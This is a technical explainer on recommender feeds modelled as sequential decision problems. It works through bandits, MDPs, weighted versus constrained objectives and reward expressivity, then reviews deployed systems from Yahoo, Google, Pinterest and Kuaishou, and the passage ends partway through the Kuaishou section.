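# Content recommendation as sequential decision-making under competing objectives

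## How a feed can be described as a series of decisions

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items a person sees from a stock too large to look through. Examples include the Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and TikTok's For You page. Most recommender systems present their choices as a feed, a list of posts or videos that the user scrolls through. The system records each click, like and skip and uses the record to choose what comes next. A feed can therefore be described as a sequential decision problem, which mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. In such a problem, an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result, and the goal is to do well over the whole sequence. Doing well is hard to define for a feed because a post should be recent, well made, new to the user, satisfying in hindsight and harmless, and a choice that helps with one of these often hurts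 another.

Companies keep most of their ranking code secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common outline from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's content rules, or flags them for a lower position. Candidate generation cuts what remains, possibly millions of items, to 500 or so that might plausibly interest this user. A ranking model then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each candidate, and a formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, roughly like this:

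score = w₁·Pr(like) + w₂·Pr(comment) + w₃·Pr(share) − w₄·Pr(low-quality news)

The last term stands for a group of "integrity signals" from the moderation stage. Scoring items one at a time can fill a screen with ten posts about the same outrage, so a final pass reorders the top of the list. Instagram's Explore view, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author. The user sees the resulting ordered list, which engineers call a slate. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes much the same sequence, with diversity, fairness and monetisation considered in the final reordering.

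This pipeline has been standard for about a decade and is now changing. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes replacing it stage by stage with generative models whose design borrows from large language models. Tencent's new ranker still scores each item separately, while another of its models generates the whole slate as a single output. Both run behind the company's existing safety and duplicate filters, so moderation remains a separate step. The change affects the mathematics mainly through what counts as one decision, which can be a single item or a whole list. YouTube researchers have worked on ranking whole lists for long-term satisfaction.

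A platform may care about advertising revenue, contented users or even civic goals, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nobody has a good way of connecting these to the choice of one post at one moment. The formula uses likes and comments because engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, watch time and shares, gives feedback on every post. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for the platform's other goals. For example, YouTube ranked by click-through until 2012, got a flood of clickbait thumbnails, and switched to watch time.

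The scoring formula doesn't account for what the user will be like tomorrow, or even three posts from now, and including that requires a different kind of model.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual definition, whose parts translate to a feed as follows.

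- The states, S. A state is what the model records about the user, the available items and the moment before a choice.
- The actions, A: the items or slates that the system could show.
- The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a): the chance that showing a in state s leads to state s′.
- The reward, r(s, a): the number that the model is told to accumulate, such as minutes watched or likes.
- The discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a like ten posts from now counts about a third as much as a like on this post; with γ = 0.5, about a thousandth.

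"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The designer therefore has to include in the state any past information that affects those probabilities.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the recommender chooses what to show in each state. Its value from a starting state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average from there. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

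V(s) = maxₐ ( r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) )

The equation defines the value of a situation as the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible next states. This reduces a question about an endless future to a comparison between one step and the next. Roijers and colleagues restate a theorem for the case of a single reward that adds up over time: at least one optimal policy takes the same fixed action every time it is in a given state. This guarantee no longer holds when there are several objectives.

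Recommender research defines the state, action and reward in fairly uniform ways. In *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), the state is an encoding of the items the user has interacted with, the action is the next item to recommend, and the reward is feedback such as a like or dislike. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a web-scale feed in the same terms. It aims to raise engagement over a whole session, and it uses a simulator of user feedback so that the system can explore offline.

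The contextual bandit is a simpler relative of the MDP that keeps the state (called the "context") and the reward but drops the transitions. Each choice uses what is known now and is assumed to have no effect on later situations, which is mathematically the same as setting γ to zero. The scoring formula above implicitly makes the same assumption. This assumption makes learning far easier because the system can learn from each impression on its own.

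In a partially observed MDP, a harder variant, the system cannot see the state. This is surely the realistic case, since no log records whether someone is bored, or opened the app to kill time or to find out about an earthquake. The system gets only observations that hint at the state. It keeps a belief (a probability for each possible state), updates it after each observation and uses it to choose actions. Roijers and colleagues note that solving such models over an unlimited horizon is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm handles every case.

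### Where each goal can enter

The MDP leaves the designer several places to put a goal, and the choice affects what the system is able to learn.

Timeliness fits most naturally in the state, as the age of each item. The same news story may earn a high reward at nine in the morning and a low one the next day. If the state omits age, the model cannot represent why the reward falls, and the Markov property fails. Novelty can be handled similarly, through past exposure. If the state counts how often the user has seen an author or topic, the reward can fall with each repetition. Instagram's penalty on successive posts from one author is a limited version of this that considers only posts in the current list.

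The reward usually includes quality as a predicted score. For example, another model estimates whether an article is low-quality news, and its estimate becomes one term in the reward sum. The recommender then optimizes for that estimate, including any errors in it.

If a platform asks people on Thursday how they felt about Wednesday's session, the reward is zero for many steps, followed by a single number. A bandit algorithm can't use this delayed reward, because it credits each reward to the most recent choice. Modeling the feed as a Markov decision process (MDP) makes it possible, at least in principle, to use the Bellman equation to assign credit to the earlier posts, though one answer about hundreds of posts gives little information about each.

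The designer must also decide how to treat harm. They can multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the reward, or keep a separate running total that must not exceed a limit. A small example shows how much this choice and the discount factor matter.

### A user who tires

Suppose a user is always in one of two moods, Fresh or Tired, and the feed shows one post at a time, either bait or quality. Engagement depends on the post and the user's current mood, and the post alone determines the next mood.

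| Post | Engagement when Fresh | Engagement when Tired | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 1.0 | 0.5 | Tired |
| Quality | 0.7 | 0.2 | Fresh |

A contextual bandit compares the two posts within each mood and finds that bait yields 0.3 more reward in both. Any experiment on single posts would give the same result. But showing a user only bait yields 0.5 per post after the first, while showing only quality posts yields 0.7 per post throughout.

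The Bellman equation has one line for each mood:

V(Fresh) = max( 1.0 + γ·V(Tired), 0.7 + γ·V(Fresh) )

V(Tired) = max( 0.5 + γ·V(Tired), 0.2 + γ·V(Fresh) )

Each option is worth 0.5 less in the lower line than in the upper line, so the same post is the better choice in both moods, and being Fresh is always worth 0.5 more than being Tired. Choosing bait therefore gains 0.3 now and loses 0.5 at the next step, discounted to 0.5γ. Bait is better when 0.3 exceeds 0.5γ, which happens when γ is below 0.6. Above 0.6, always showing quality is optimal, and at 0.6 the two tie.

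At γ = 0.9, always-quality earns much more than always-bait. Starting in Fresh, always-bait earns 1.0 and then a discounted stream of 0.5s, for a total of 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.5. Always-quality earns 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7. Quality is the better first choice even over two posts. Bait followed by bait earns 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, while quality followed by bait earns 0.7 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.6.

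However, someone at the platform chooses the discount factor, rather than it being a fact about the user. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses what every user sees in every mood.

The example also shows how a platform's own data can mislead it. If the feed has always shown bait, practically all its users are Tired, and a trial quality post earns 0.2 where bait would have earned 0.5. A test that stops after that one impression makes quality posts look like a failure, even though three in a row would have earned more than three baits (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.6, against 1.5).

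### Harm as a price

Suppose each view of bait also causes harm of 0.2, and γ is 0.5, low enough that bait is the better choice if only engagement counts. There are four ways to assign one fixed post to each mood. With quality when Fresh and bait when Tired, a Fresh user never becomes Tired, so for a user who starts Fresh this is the same as always showing quality, which leaves three distinct options.

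Always-bait gives engagement of 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 and harm of 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Showing bait only when the user is Fresh gives a two-post cycle with engagement of 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. Each repeat of the cycle counts a quarter as much as the one before, so total engagement is 1.1 / 0.75 = 1.467 and total harm is 0.2 / 0.75 = 0.267. Always-quality gives engagement of 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 and no harm.

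Designers usually combine the two totals into one number with a weighted sum, engagement minus w times harm, which is called scalarisation. Applying the weight to each post and then adding up the results gives the same number, so the designer can solve the problem as an ordinary MDP. The right-hand columns below show the outcome for three weights.

| Policy, starting Fresh | Engagement | Harm | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 1 |
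|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bait | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Bait only when Fresh | 1.467 | 0.267 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Always quality | 1.4 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

At w = 0.25 all three tie. Any lower weight selects always-bait and any higher weight selects always-quality. An engineer who raised the weight gradually, hoping to shift the feed away from bait by degrees, would see no change and then a complete switch from always-bait to always-quality.

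The trade-off at a single step shows why. With a weight of w, bait's immediate lead shrinks to 0.3 − 0.2w, while the loss from leaving the user Tired is still 0.5γ. The two are equal when w = 1.5 − 2.5γ. That weight is 0.25 when γ = 0.5, but 1.5, six times as much, in a model that ignores the future (γ = 0). A team using such a model would conclude that only someone very worried about harm could prefer quality, but much of the case for quality is later engagement, which the model ignores. A weight tuned under one discount factor will therefore have a different effect under another.

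The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. All three policies here are on it, as is every other possible policy, because at γ = 0.5 each one has engagement of exactly 1.4 plus a quarter of its harm. The front is therefore a straight line from no harm to harm of 0.4, but it is straight only because of the particular numbers in this example. If bait did harm of 0.1 to a Fresh user, and still 0.2 to a Tired one, the front would bulge outwards, and the middle policy, bait only when Fresh, would be best at any weight between 0.2 and 0.5. If bait did harm of 0.3 to a Fresh user instead, the middle policy would have engagement of 1.467 and harm of 0.4, against 1.5 and 0.5 for always-bait. Neither of the other two policies would beat it on both objectives. But it would not be best at any weight, because it would beat always-quality only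 at weights below 0.167 and always-bait only at weights above 0.333.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make this standard complaint about weighted sums in *Scalar reward is not enough*, where they point out that no linear weighting can reach concave regions, or dents, in the Pareto front. How much this matters depends on whether the system may randomise. Roijers and colleagues show that choosing at random between policies on the outer edge always does at least as well as a policy in a dent. In the dented version of the example, giving four users in five always-bait and the fifth always-quality produces harm of 0.4 and engagement of 1.48, better than the 1.467 from the policy that the weights could not find. Roijers and colleagues add that randomising can be unacceptable, and give medical treatment as a possible example.

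### Harm as a limit

Instead of penalising harm in the reward, the designer can set a limit on it. A constrained MDP maximises one total while keeping others above or below given limits. The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou has used this kind of learning in production. With the original numbers and a harm limit of 0.2, always-quality is the only one of the three fixed policies that complies, and its engagement is 1.4. But the system can also choose between always-bait and always-quality with equal probability when the user arrives, then follow that policy. Average harm is then exactly 0.2 and average engagement is 1.45. A constrained problem may therefore require a random policy for the best result, whereas a single-reward problem never does.

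Lagrange multipliers connect the limit to the price. Write λ for a charge on harm, with a credit for whatever part of the allowance goes unused:

L = engagement + λ · (0.2 − harm)

The policy that maximizes L depends on λ. Below λ = 0.25 it is always-bait, which gives L = 1.5 − 0.2λ. Above 0.25 it is always-quality, which gives L = 1.4 + 0.2λ. Each maximum is an upper bound on the engagement a policy within the limit can achieve. The lowest bound, at λ = 0.25, is 1.45, which equals the true optimum. The multiplier λ is also the exchange rate between the limit and engagement, so relaxing the limit by 0.1 would increase engagement by 0.025.

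*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lowest bound matches the optimum for discounted constrained MDPs in general, provided the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. The proof relies on mixing policies. If one policy achieves one pair of totals and another achieves a second pair, some policy achieves any weighted average of the two. Weights and limits therefore trace out the same Pareto front. Paternain and colleagues still prefer limits because there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the totals it produces. A manager can state a limit on total harm and an auditor can check it, which is not true of a rule that harm counts 0.25.

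In the example, all policies tie at the correct multiplier, 0.25, so knowing the multiplier doesn't help choose a policy. An algorithm that searches for the multiplier and the policy together raises λ when harm exceeds the limit and lowers it when harm is below the limit. When λ is slightly under 0.25, the algorithm runs always-bait, which does twice the permitted harm, so it raises λ. When λ is slightly over 0.25, it runs always-quality, which does no harm, so it lowers λ again. The algorithm therefore keeps switching between the two policies and never settles.

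Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a patrolling problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. No fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees a policy that meets the requirement, and adjusting the multipliers does not in general converge to such a policy. Their method makes the multipliers part of the state and keeps updating them while the system runs. The agent's behaviour then shifts back and forth, which meets the requirement over the long run with near-optimal reward.

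Related methods, such as the one in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), add the running total of the constraint to the state. In the Fresh/Tired case, a feed that tracks how much harm it has done can show one bait post and then only quality posts, which gives engagement of 1.45 and harm of 0.2 without a coin flip.

The theorem also assumes that we know how users respond. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a case in which the transition probabilities are known only to within a range and the policy must work even in the worst case. The gap between the bound and the optimum then reopens, and it closes again only when the range shrinks to a point. No platform knows precisely how fast its users tire, so for a feed the equivalence of penalty weights and limits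 is best treated as an idealisation.

A limit on an expected, discounted total is also weaker than it sounds. Under the coin toss, half the users see only bait and suffer harm of 0.4, twice the limit, although the average meets it. The feed that shows one bait post and no more gives every user harm of exactly 0.2. A third feed could show one quality post first and only bait after that, and discounting would again bring the harm to 0.2, with engagement of 1.45. All three are equal in the model, though most people would not consider them so. Anyone who writes such a limit into a system or a regulation therefore needs to specify whether it applies to each user or to the average, and over what period.

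### What a single reward cannot express

Much of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, assumes that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis. The Fresh/Tired example casts doubt on it, but whether the example refutes it depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal.

In a weak sense, a reward expresses a goal if it makes the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this condition is almost trivial, since for any policy that fixes one action per state, some reward makes it optimal. They require the reward to rank all policies in the intended order, because no learning algorithm finds the true optimum in a complex environment, so the reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too. That seems the right standard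 for a feed, where engineers routinely compare one imperfect version with another.

By that standard, a single reward can express very few goals that combine several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) reproduces a ranking based on several objectives, then the ranking is a linear weighting of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes three familiar kinds of goal: satisfying a limit first and then maximising the rest, giving one objective strict priority over another, and judging a policy by its worst score on any objective. For example, under the harm limit of 0.2, the coin-tossing feed ranks above always-quality, which ranks above always-bait. A weighted sum can't reproduce this ranking because it gives the coin-tossing feed the average of the other two feeds' scores, and an average can't be higher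 than both.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers a wider range of tasks, including a bare list of acceptable policies. One of its examples of a task that no Markov reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. The equivalent for a feed might be a bilingual service that may show everything in French or everything in English but must not mix them. If the state doesn't record which language came before, any reward that makes both single-language policies optimal also makes mixtures of them optimal. Rewards also can't separate policies that differ only in a situation that never arises. The fourth Fresh/Tired policy would give bait to a Tired user, but a user who starts Fresh never becomes Tired under it, so no reward can rank it below always-quality from that start.

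Such cases also arise when the lists of acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the lists were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

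The results depend on the choice of state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues require the reward to be Markov in the same state space that describes the environment. Adding the previous language to the state makes the bilingual rule easy to reward, and adding the harm done so far lets a feed keep within a budget. But each addition multiplies the number of states, and Abel and colleagues say that a reward that may depend on the whole history is a doubtful target for learning.

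Skalse and Abate identify two more kinds of goal that a Markov reward cannot, in general, express. The first is caution, such as preferring a policy that reliably yields 5 to one that yields 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble has the higher average. The coin-tossing feed is an example, with harm in place of money. The second is modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. A rule that users must always have a way out of a narrow run of topics, whether or not they take it, has the same form.

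A weighted sum can still be used, and it is the correct tool when the objectives trade off at a constant rate, as with minerals that each have a market price. Vamplew and colleagues still argue for keeping the rewards separate, because a system that has learned about each objective can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while one that has only received the combined number has to learn again. Roijers and colleagues add that setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which is harder than choosing among real alternatives. A product manager asked for the right value of w for the Fresh/Tired user can only guess, but can probably choose between 1.5 with harm of 0.4 and 1.4 with no harm.

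## News and new videos: how timeliness and novelty enter the model

In 2009 the Today Module on Yahoo's front page showed four articles and featured one with a large picture and a summary. Human editors picked the candidate articles and refreshed the pool every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) modelled the choice of the featured article as a contextual bandit, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

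Collaborative filtering, a common alternative, recommends what similar users have liked. It works best when items stay available long enough for many users' histories to overlap. News articles don't, and many visitors had no history. The system therefore had to learn about each article while it was still current, and it could do so only by showing the article to users. Exploitation means showing the article with the best record so far, and exploration means showing a less certain one to learn about it. A bandit doesn't model how a choice changes the user, but it accounts for how the choice changes the system's knowledge. It also suits a changing pool of articles. In the simplest version, each article has its own estimates, so editors can add or remove one without affecting the rest.

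The crudest way to explore, ε-greedy, shows a random article on a small fraction ε of visits and the apparent best on the others. Li and colleagues proposed LinUCB, which favours the articles it is least sure about. It shows the article a with the highest score:

score(a) = xᵀθₐ + α · √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

- x is a list of numbers describing the user. In the Yahoo test there were six: five for how closely the user resembled each of five groups of readers, and a constant 1.
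- θₐ is a list of weights that the system estimates from past responses to article a, so xᵀθₐ is the predicted chance of a click.
- Aₐ is a matrix that starts as the identity and grows each time the system shows the article. The square root is therefore large when few similar users have seen it.
- α sets how much that uncertainty counts.

The score is the top of a plausible range for the click rate, which explains the "UCB" (upper confidence bound) in the name.

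Suppose x is the constant 1 and α is 0.3. Then Aₐ is one plus the number of showings, and θₐ is clicks divided by Aₐ. An established article with 10 clicks from 99 showings scores 10/100 + 0.3/√100 = 0.13. A new article scores 0 + 0.3/√1 = 0.30, so the system shows it. Without a click, its score falls to 0.134 after four showings and 0.122 after five, and the system goes back to showing the established article. A click on the first showing would have raised the new article's score to 0.5 + 0.3/√2 = 0.71. With more features in x, the estimated click rate and its uncertainty depend on the type of reader, so if the system has shown an article only to retired people, its estimate for teenagers remains uncertain.

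Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged traffic in which Yahoo had shown articles at random. The algorithm went through the log visit by visit, and a visit counted only if the algorithm chose the article that the visitor had actually seen. This is a simple form of off-policy evaluation, which uses data recorded under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. On about 36 million events from one week in May 2009, LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% higher than that of an ε-greedy method that treated all users alike.

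Most of that gain came from personalisation. An ε-greedy method with the same user features gained 10.8%, while upper confidence bounds without user features gained nothing. Exploration mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, personalised ε-greedy gained 2.3%, upper confidence bounds without user features gained 9.7%, and a version of LinUCB that applies what it learns about one article to others gained 20.1%. A platform with millions of uploads and few views for each is closer to the 1% case.

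The replay gives an unbiased estimate only if visits are independent, so it could not have detected a user who tires, as in the Fresh/Tired example. LinUCB gives a click from this morning the same weight as one from a minute ago, so a stale story keeps its high estimated click rate until enough readers ignore it or an editor removes it.

### What the news system DRN added

A bandit counts only the immediate click, so it doesn't distinguish between an article that satisfies a reader's interest and one that leads to more reading. *DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who is equally likely to click on a thunderstorm alert and a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. After the alert the user needs no more storm news, but after the Bryant story the user will probably read more about basketball. An MDP includes those later clicks and therefore ranks the Bryant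 story higher. Counting future clicks has a risk, however, since the storm alert may well be more useful to the user.

DRN ran for a month in a commercial news app. In the app's data, articles received their last click an average of 4.1 hours after publication. The state describes the time of the request, the article's age and what the user has clicked over the past hour, six hours, day, week and year. The action is an article, described by features such as its topic, provider and recent clicks. Because the article's age is an input, the system can learn directly how fast news goes stale. A neural network estimates each article's value, as defined by the Bellman equation, and the system updates the network every hour.

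The reward is 1 for a click plus 0.05 times an "activeness" score, which measures how regularly the user comes back. The score starts at 0.5, decays to about 0.18 over a day without a visit, and rises by 0.32 at each return, up to a maximum of 1. If someone opens the app once a day, their score therefore returns to about 0.5 at each visit.

DRN used a discount factor of 0.4, which Zheng and colleagues chose, along with the other settings, by searching for the highest click rate. In the Fresh/Tired example, any discount factor below 0.6 leads the recommender to show bait. The two values are not directly comparable, because a step in that example is a single post and a step in DRN is a request for a whole list.

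To explore, DRN copies its network and randomly changes the copy's weights by up to 10%. It then shows the user a mix of articles from the two networks' lists. If the user responds better to the copy's articles, DRN moves the main network's weights slightly towards the copy's. The aim is to try plausible alternatives, whereas ε-greedy would insert articles unrelated to the user's interests.

The table gives the online results. Similarity is measured among the articles that users clicked, so a lower number means more variety.

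| Method | Click rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 0.75% | 0.264 |
| DRN's network, immediate clicks only | 1.00% | 0.155 |
| With future reward | 1.11% | 0.194 |
| With future reward and activeness | 0.89% | 0.171 |
| The same, with ε-greedy exploration | 0.83% | 0.191 |
| The same, with the altered copy instead | 1.13% | 0.122 |

The full system's click rate was about 50% above LinUCB's, but the better network accounts for most of that. The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison of a bandit with an MDP, because only the future reward differs. Adding the future reward raised clicks by 11% and made the clicked articles more alike. In an offline test on six months of logs, the same change raised clicks by about 5%. Activeness and exploration made little difference in that test, as expected, because a fixed log doesn't include users' responses to articles they weren't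 shown.

In the online test, the activeness term cut the click rate by a fifth, and only the altered-copy exploration made up the loss. A lower click rate might be acceptable if users returned sooner, but Zheng and colleagues give no figures on whether they did. They also divided 64,610 users among ten methods and report no margins of error, so the small gaps in the table may be noise.

### Three meanings of novelty

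People use "novelty" for at least three properties. An item can be new to the platform, such as a video uploaded a minute ago, and the model needs only the item's age or view count to represent this. An item can also be new to the user, as a 1970s film may be to a teenager. A state that counts past exposure covers this, except for whatever the user saw elsewhere. Finally, an item can differ from the others in the slate. If a channel uploads the same prank every day, each video is new to the platform and to every user, but a feed full of them has no variety.

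Stamenković, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds*, put novelty and diversity into the reward of a recommender for online shops. Their reward has three parts:

- accuracy: 1 for the item that the user actually clicked next
- diversity: 1 − cos(last click, top pick), where the cosine measures how similar the user's last clicked item is to the system's top pick
- novelty: 0 if the top pick is among the most popular 10% of items, and 1 otherwise

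The novelty reward uses unpopularity as a proxy for "new to this user", on the assumption that people are less likely to have come across unpopular items. The diversity reward compares the recommended item with the user's last click, so it encourages variety over a session but not within a single list. The weighted sum of the three rewards is used as an extra training signal for an ordinary model that predicts the next click.

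They tried this with four prediction models on two sets of shopping logs, and accuracy was higher than without the extra signal in all eight cases. Without the signal, a model called SASRec had the user's next click in its top ten 30.9% of the time on one of the datasets, and its top tens for all users together covered 63.0% of the catalogue. Rewarding accuracy alone raised accuracy to 33.0% but cut coverage to 54.9%. Rewarding accuracy, diversity and novelty together raised the two figures to 35.2% and 66.7%. In the test they show, rewarding only novelty pushed accuracy below that of the original model, and rewarding only diversity did so to a lesser extent, but rewarding those two together did not.

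So novelty and diversity improved without reducing accuracy, but accuracy here means predicting a click in an old log, where the shopper chose from the items the site offered at the time. The test therefore doesn't measure how shoppers would react to less familiar products. Coverage is also a property of the whole system. As Stamenković and colleagues point out, a site that showed everyone the same ten dissimilar products would give each user a varied list but cover almost none of its catalogue.

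### Why ordinary experiments miss the benefit of exploration

Live traffic gives better evidence if the experiment can detect the benefit. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish exploring users' interests from exploring items, and focus on exploring items. They worked at Google and ran their tests on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users.

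The usual test randomly splits users into two groups and gives one of them the new system. If the new system shows more untried videos, only that group sees the additional failures. When a video succeeds, the ranking model learns that it is good and shows it to both groups. The difference between the groups therefore mostly reflects the failures. Su and colleagues note that such tests of exploration often find no change in engagement, or a loss.

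Their solution is to split the videos as well as the users. Each group might contain 5% of users and 5% of videos, and users see only their own group's videos. All of a creator's videos go in the same group. The proportions matter because 5% of users exploring all the videos would barely change any video's exposure.

In the main experiment, the new system reserved some slots for recent or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these slots once it had enough positive responses, and Su and colleagues counted only the positive responses it received after that. The number of videos with more than 100 such responses within a week rose by 119%, and the number with more than 1,000 rose by 59%. Over three months, the number passing thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million rose by about 50%, so exploration had found future hits as well as minor successes.

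To test whether users benefit from a larger pool, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the loss of successful videos, and the effect grew over time. This is good evidence that shrinking the pool does harm but weaker evidence that enlarging it helps, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

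The training data cause a similar leak, because both groups' models normally learn from the same logs. Su and colleagues instead trained one model only on data from a system that explored and another only on data from a system that did not. The first model produced higher user satisfaction, and its advantage was still growing after three months.

They also tested a descendant of LinUCB that computes uncertainty from the last layer of the ranking network, then draws each video's score at random from the range of plausible values (Thompson sampling). Uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, so the method favoured them without an explicit rule. Positive responses to videos less than an hour old rose by 1.5%, and the number of topics each user responded to rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users also rose over the six weeks, this time in an ordinary user-split test.

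### Giving new items a place

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), from another Google team, describes a reserved slot in more detail. The main system fills every position except one, which goes to recent or little-seen items. This resembles a constraint more than a weight, because these items get a fixed share of the feed however poorly they would score against established ones.

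After a month, 7.2% more items were getting over 1,000 views a day. Viewing time for small creators rose by 5.5%, and total viewing time fell by 0.12%. Creators in the test group also uploaded more, and the increase grew over the month. Wang and colleagues consider the small loss worthwhile in the long run, but a one-month test cannot establish that.

A model that relies on an item's content can fill the slot with a video that nobody has watched. A model that learns from the latest clicks finds the right viewers faster, but only after somebody has clicked. Using the click-based model alone increased positive responses to new items but reduced viewing time for small creators by 1.4%. Wang and colleagues settled on using the content-based model for 80% of requests and the click-based model for the rest.

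Pinterest, an image-sharing service with over half a billion users, uses a bonus much like LinUCB's. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao et al., 2026) describes the system, which Pinterest has built up since 2024 for its home feed, search and related-items pages. One component adds α / √(1 + β · impressions) to an item's score, which with β = 1 is the bonus in the worked example above. This bonus ignores what the item is about, so the final ranking stage uses a fuller version with features from the neural network.

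Improving the ranking model's inputs helped more than the exploration bonuses did. The model relied heavily on past engagement, which new items lack, so its predictions for them were too low. Randomly hiding the engagement figures during training made the model rely more on content. On the related-items page, this and other improvements to the model's inputs raised engagement with under-explored items by 18.5%. A separate index of unexplored items added 16.9%, the simple bonus 3.1%, and the fuller bonus another 5.3%. These figures add up separate launches, so they are only a rough guide to the contribution of each part. They suggest that much of what looks like a need for exploration is a prediction error, and that correcting the error hurts users less than showing them uncertain items.

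Gudmundsson and colleagues also object to splitting users and videos together. Pinterest has too many separate stocks of content to divide consistently. Users who see only a small part of the stock also have a worse experience, as Su and colleagues' own results imply, so the test cannot measure how they would respond to all of it. Pinterest instead uses ordinary user-split tests that count positive engagement with under-explored items. Some of the benefit still leaks to the control group, but Gudmundsson and colleagues say the leak is minimal.

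To measure long-term effects, Pinterest keeps a group of users who see nothing created after a certain date. It removes an equal amount of content at random for the comparison group, so the test measures the value of newer content rather than of a larger pool. In 2025, newer content raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%, more than five times its effect on other sessions in North America. How much freshness should count in a reward therefore depends on what users came to do.

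The rise in uploads in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that creators respond too, which all of these models leave out. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) simulates 50 users and 10 creators, where each creator's state consists of preferred topics and satisfaction with the platform. Exposure and good feedback raise satisfaction, neglect lowers it, and a creator whose satisfaction falls below a threshold leaves. The recommender maximises (1 − λ) times the user's long-run reward plus λ times the gain to the creator from being recommended rather than passed over. When extra exposure mattered most to creators who had little, values of λ up to about 0.6 helped creators with little loss to users, and some values helped both. In another version, satisfaction rose in proportion to exposure, but faster for one group of creators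 than for the other. The recommender then favoured the more responsive group, and creators' total reward rose while fewer of them stayed.

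## Kuaishou: maximising watch time subject to limits

Engineers at the short-video app Kuaishou wanted to maximise watch time without losing many likes, shares and comments. Their limits apply to how users respond, rather than to what the feed shows, as a reserved slot does. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) states this problem as a constrained MDP and reports that the resulting system went into full production.

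One session is an episode, which starts when the user opens the app and ends when the user leaves. At each step the system picks a video. The state describes the user, the user's recent viewing and the candidate videos. The reward is a list of numbers r₁, …, rₘ, where r₁ is watch time and the others are responses such as likes, shares and comments. Each response has its own discount factor, so a policy π has m separate values, V₁ to Vₘ. The problem is to

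maximise V₁(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ Cᵢ for i = 2, …, m.

The limits Cᵢ are floors, whereas the harm limit in the Fresh/Tired example was a ceiling, but the mathematics is the same.

Watch time comes first for commercial reasons. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, an earlier version of the work, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) argue that companies compete for scarce attention. Sharing on one app doesn't stop anyone sharing on another, so responses other than watch time "could be sacrificed mildly". An episode ends when the user closes the app and nothing later counts, so the model cannot penalise a session that keeps someone up until two in the morning and puts them off the app for a week.

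### Why one value estimate is not enough

The usual approach to a constrained MDP is to add the rewards together, weighting each secondary reward by a Lagrange multiplier, and learn the value of the total. This forces all the rewards to share one discount factor. It also mixes signals that arrive at very different rates, since every view produces some watch time but dozens of views may pass without a like.

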